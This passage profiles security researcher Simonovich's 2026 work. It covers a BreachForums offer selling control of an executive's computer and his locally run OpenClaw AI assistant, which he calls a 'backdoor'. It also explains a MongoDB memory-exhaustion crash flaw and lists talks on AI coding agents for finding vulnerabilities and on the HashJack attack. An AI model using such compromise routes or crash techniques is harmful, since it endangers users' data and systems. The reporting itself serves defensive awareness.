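In February 2026 Simonovich reported that a BreachForums user was offering, for $25,000 in cryptocurrency, full control of a computer belonging to the chief executive of a small British automation company. The offer included the executive's OpenClaw, a free AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files, write emails and run programs. It also included his conversations with the assistant about his family and finances, and keys to a trading account.

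Simonovich (2026), in *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor*, argued that OpenClaw had already collected much of what an intruder would normally spend weeks learning, such as who matters in a company and where it keeps its data, and had stored it in unencrypted files. The argument is sound, but the case is uncertain. It involves an offer from a forum seller who had joined that month and had no reputation there, and Simonovich doesn't say that he verified the offer. He also doesn't explain how the seller got in, so "backdoor" may be the wrong word for an assistant whose main value was the information it held.

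The next month he returned to databases, which he had studied at Imperva. *New MongoDB Vulnerability Allows Instant Remote Server Takedown (CVE-2026-25611)* (Simonovich, 2026) described a flaw in MongoDB, a widely used database program. When a MongoDB server received a compressed message, it reserved memory based on the size the sender claimed, before checking that size. An attacker could crash the server without logging in by sending small messages that made it reserve about a thousand times their size in memory. NIST's *CVE-2026-25611 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, also describes unauthenticated messages that exhaust a server's memory and crash it.

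Simonovich wrote that more than 207,000 MongoDB servers were reachable from the internet. This count doesn't show how many were vulnerable. MongoDB has patched the flaw, and Simonovich advised its customers to install the update and limit who can connect to their servers. He gave similar advice to owners of exposed cloud databases in 2020.

The day after that report, he was due to speak at RootedCON in Madrid with Inga Cherny, a colleague at Cato CTRL. Their talk was about how security researchers can use AI coding agents to find vulnerabilities, according to Cato Networks (2026). Cato doesn't say whether he used one to find the MongoDB flaw.

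His RSA Conference session with Maor, scheduled for 23 March, was about criminals' mistakes. Cato Networks (2026) wrote that errors such as using traceable cryptocurrency, reusing infrastructure and accidentally revealing identities had helped police bring down criminal groups. In May he was due to present HashJack at the Ekoparty conference in Miami. Cato Networks (2026) said the talk would explain how to reproduce the attack safely and test software against it.
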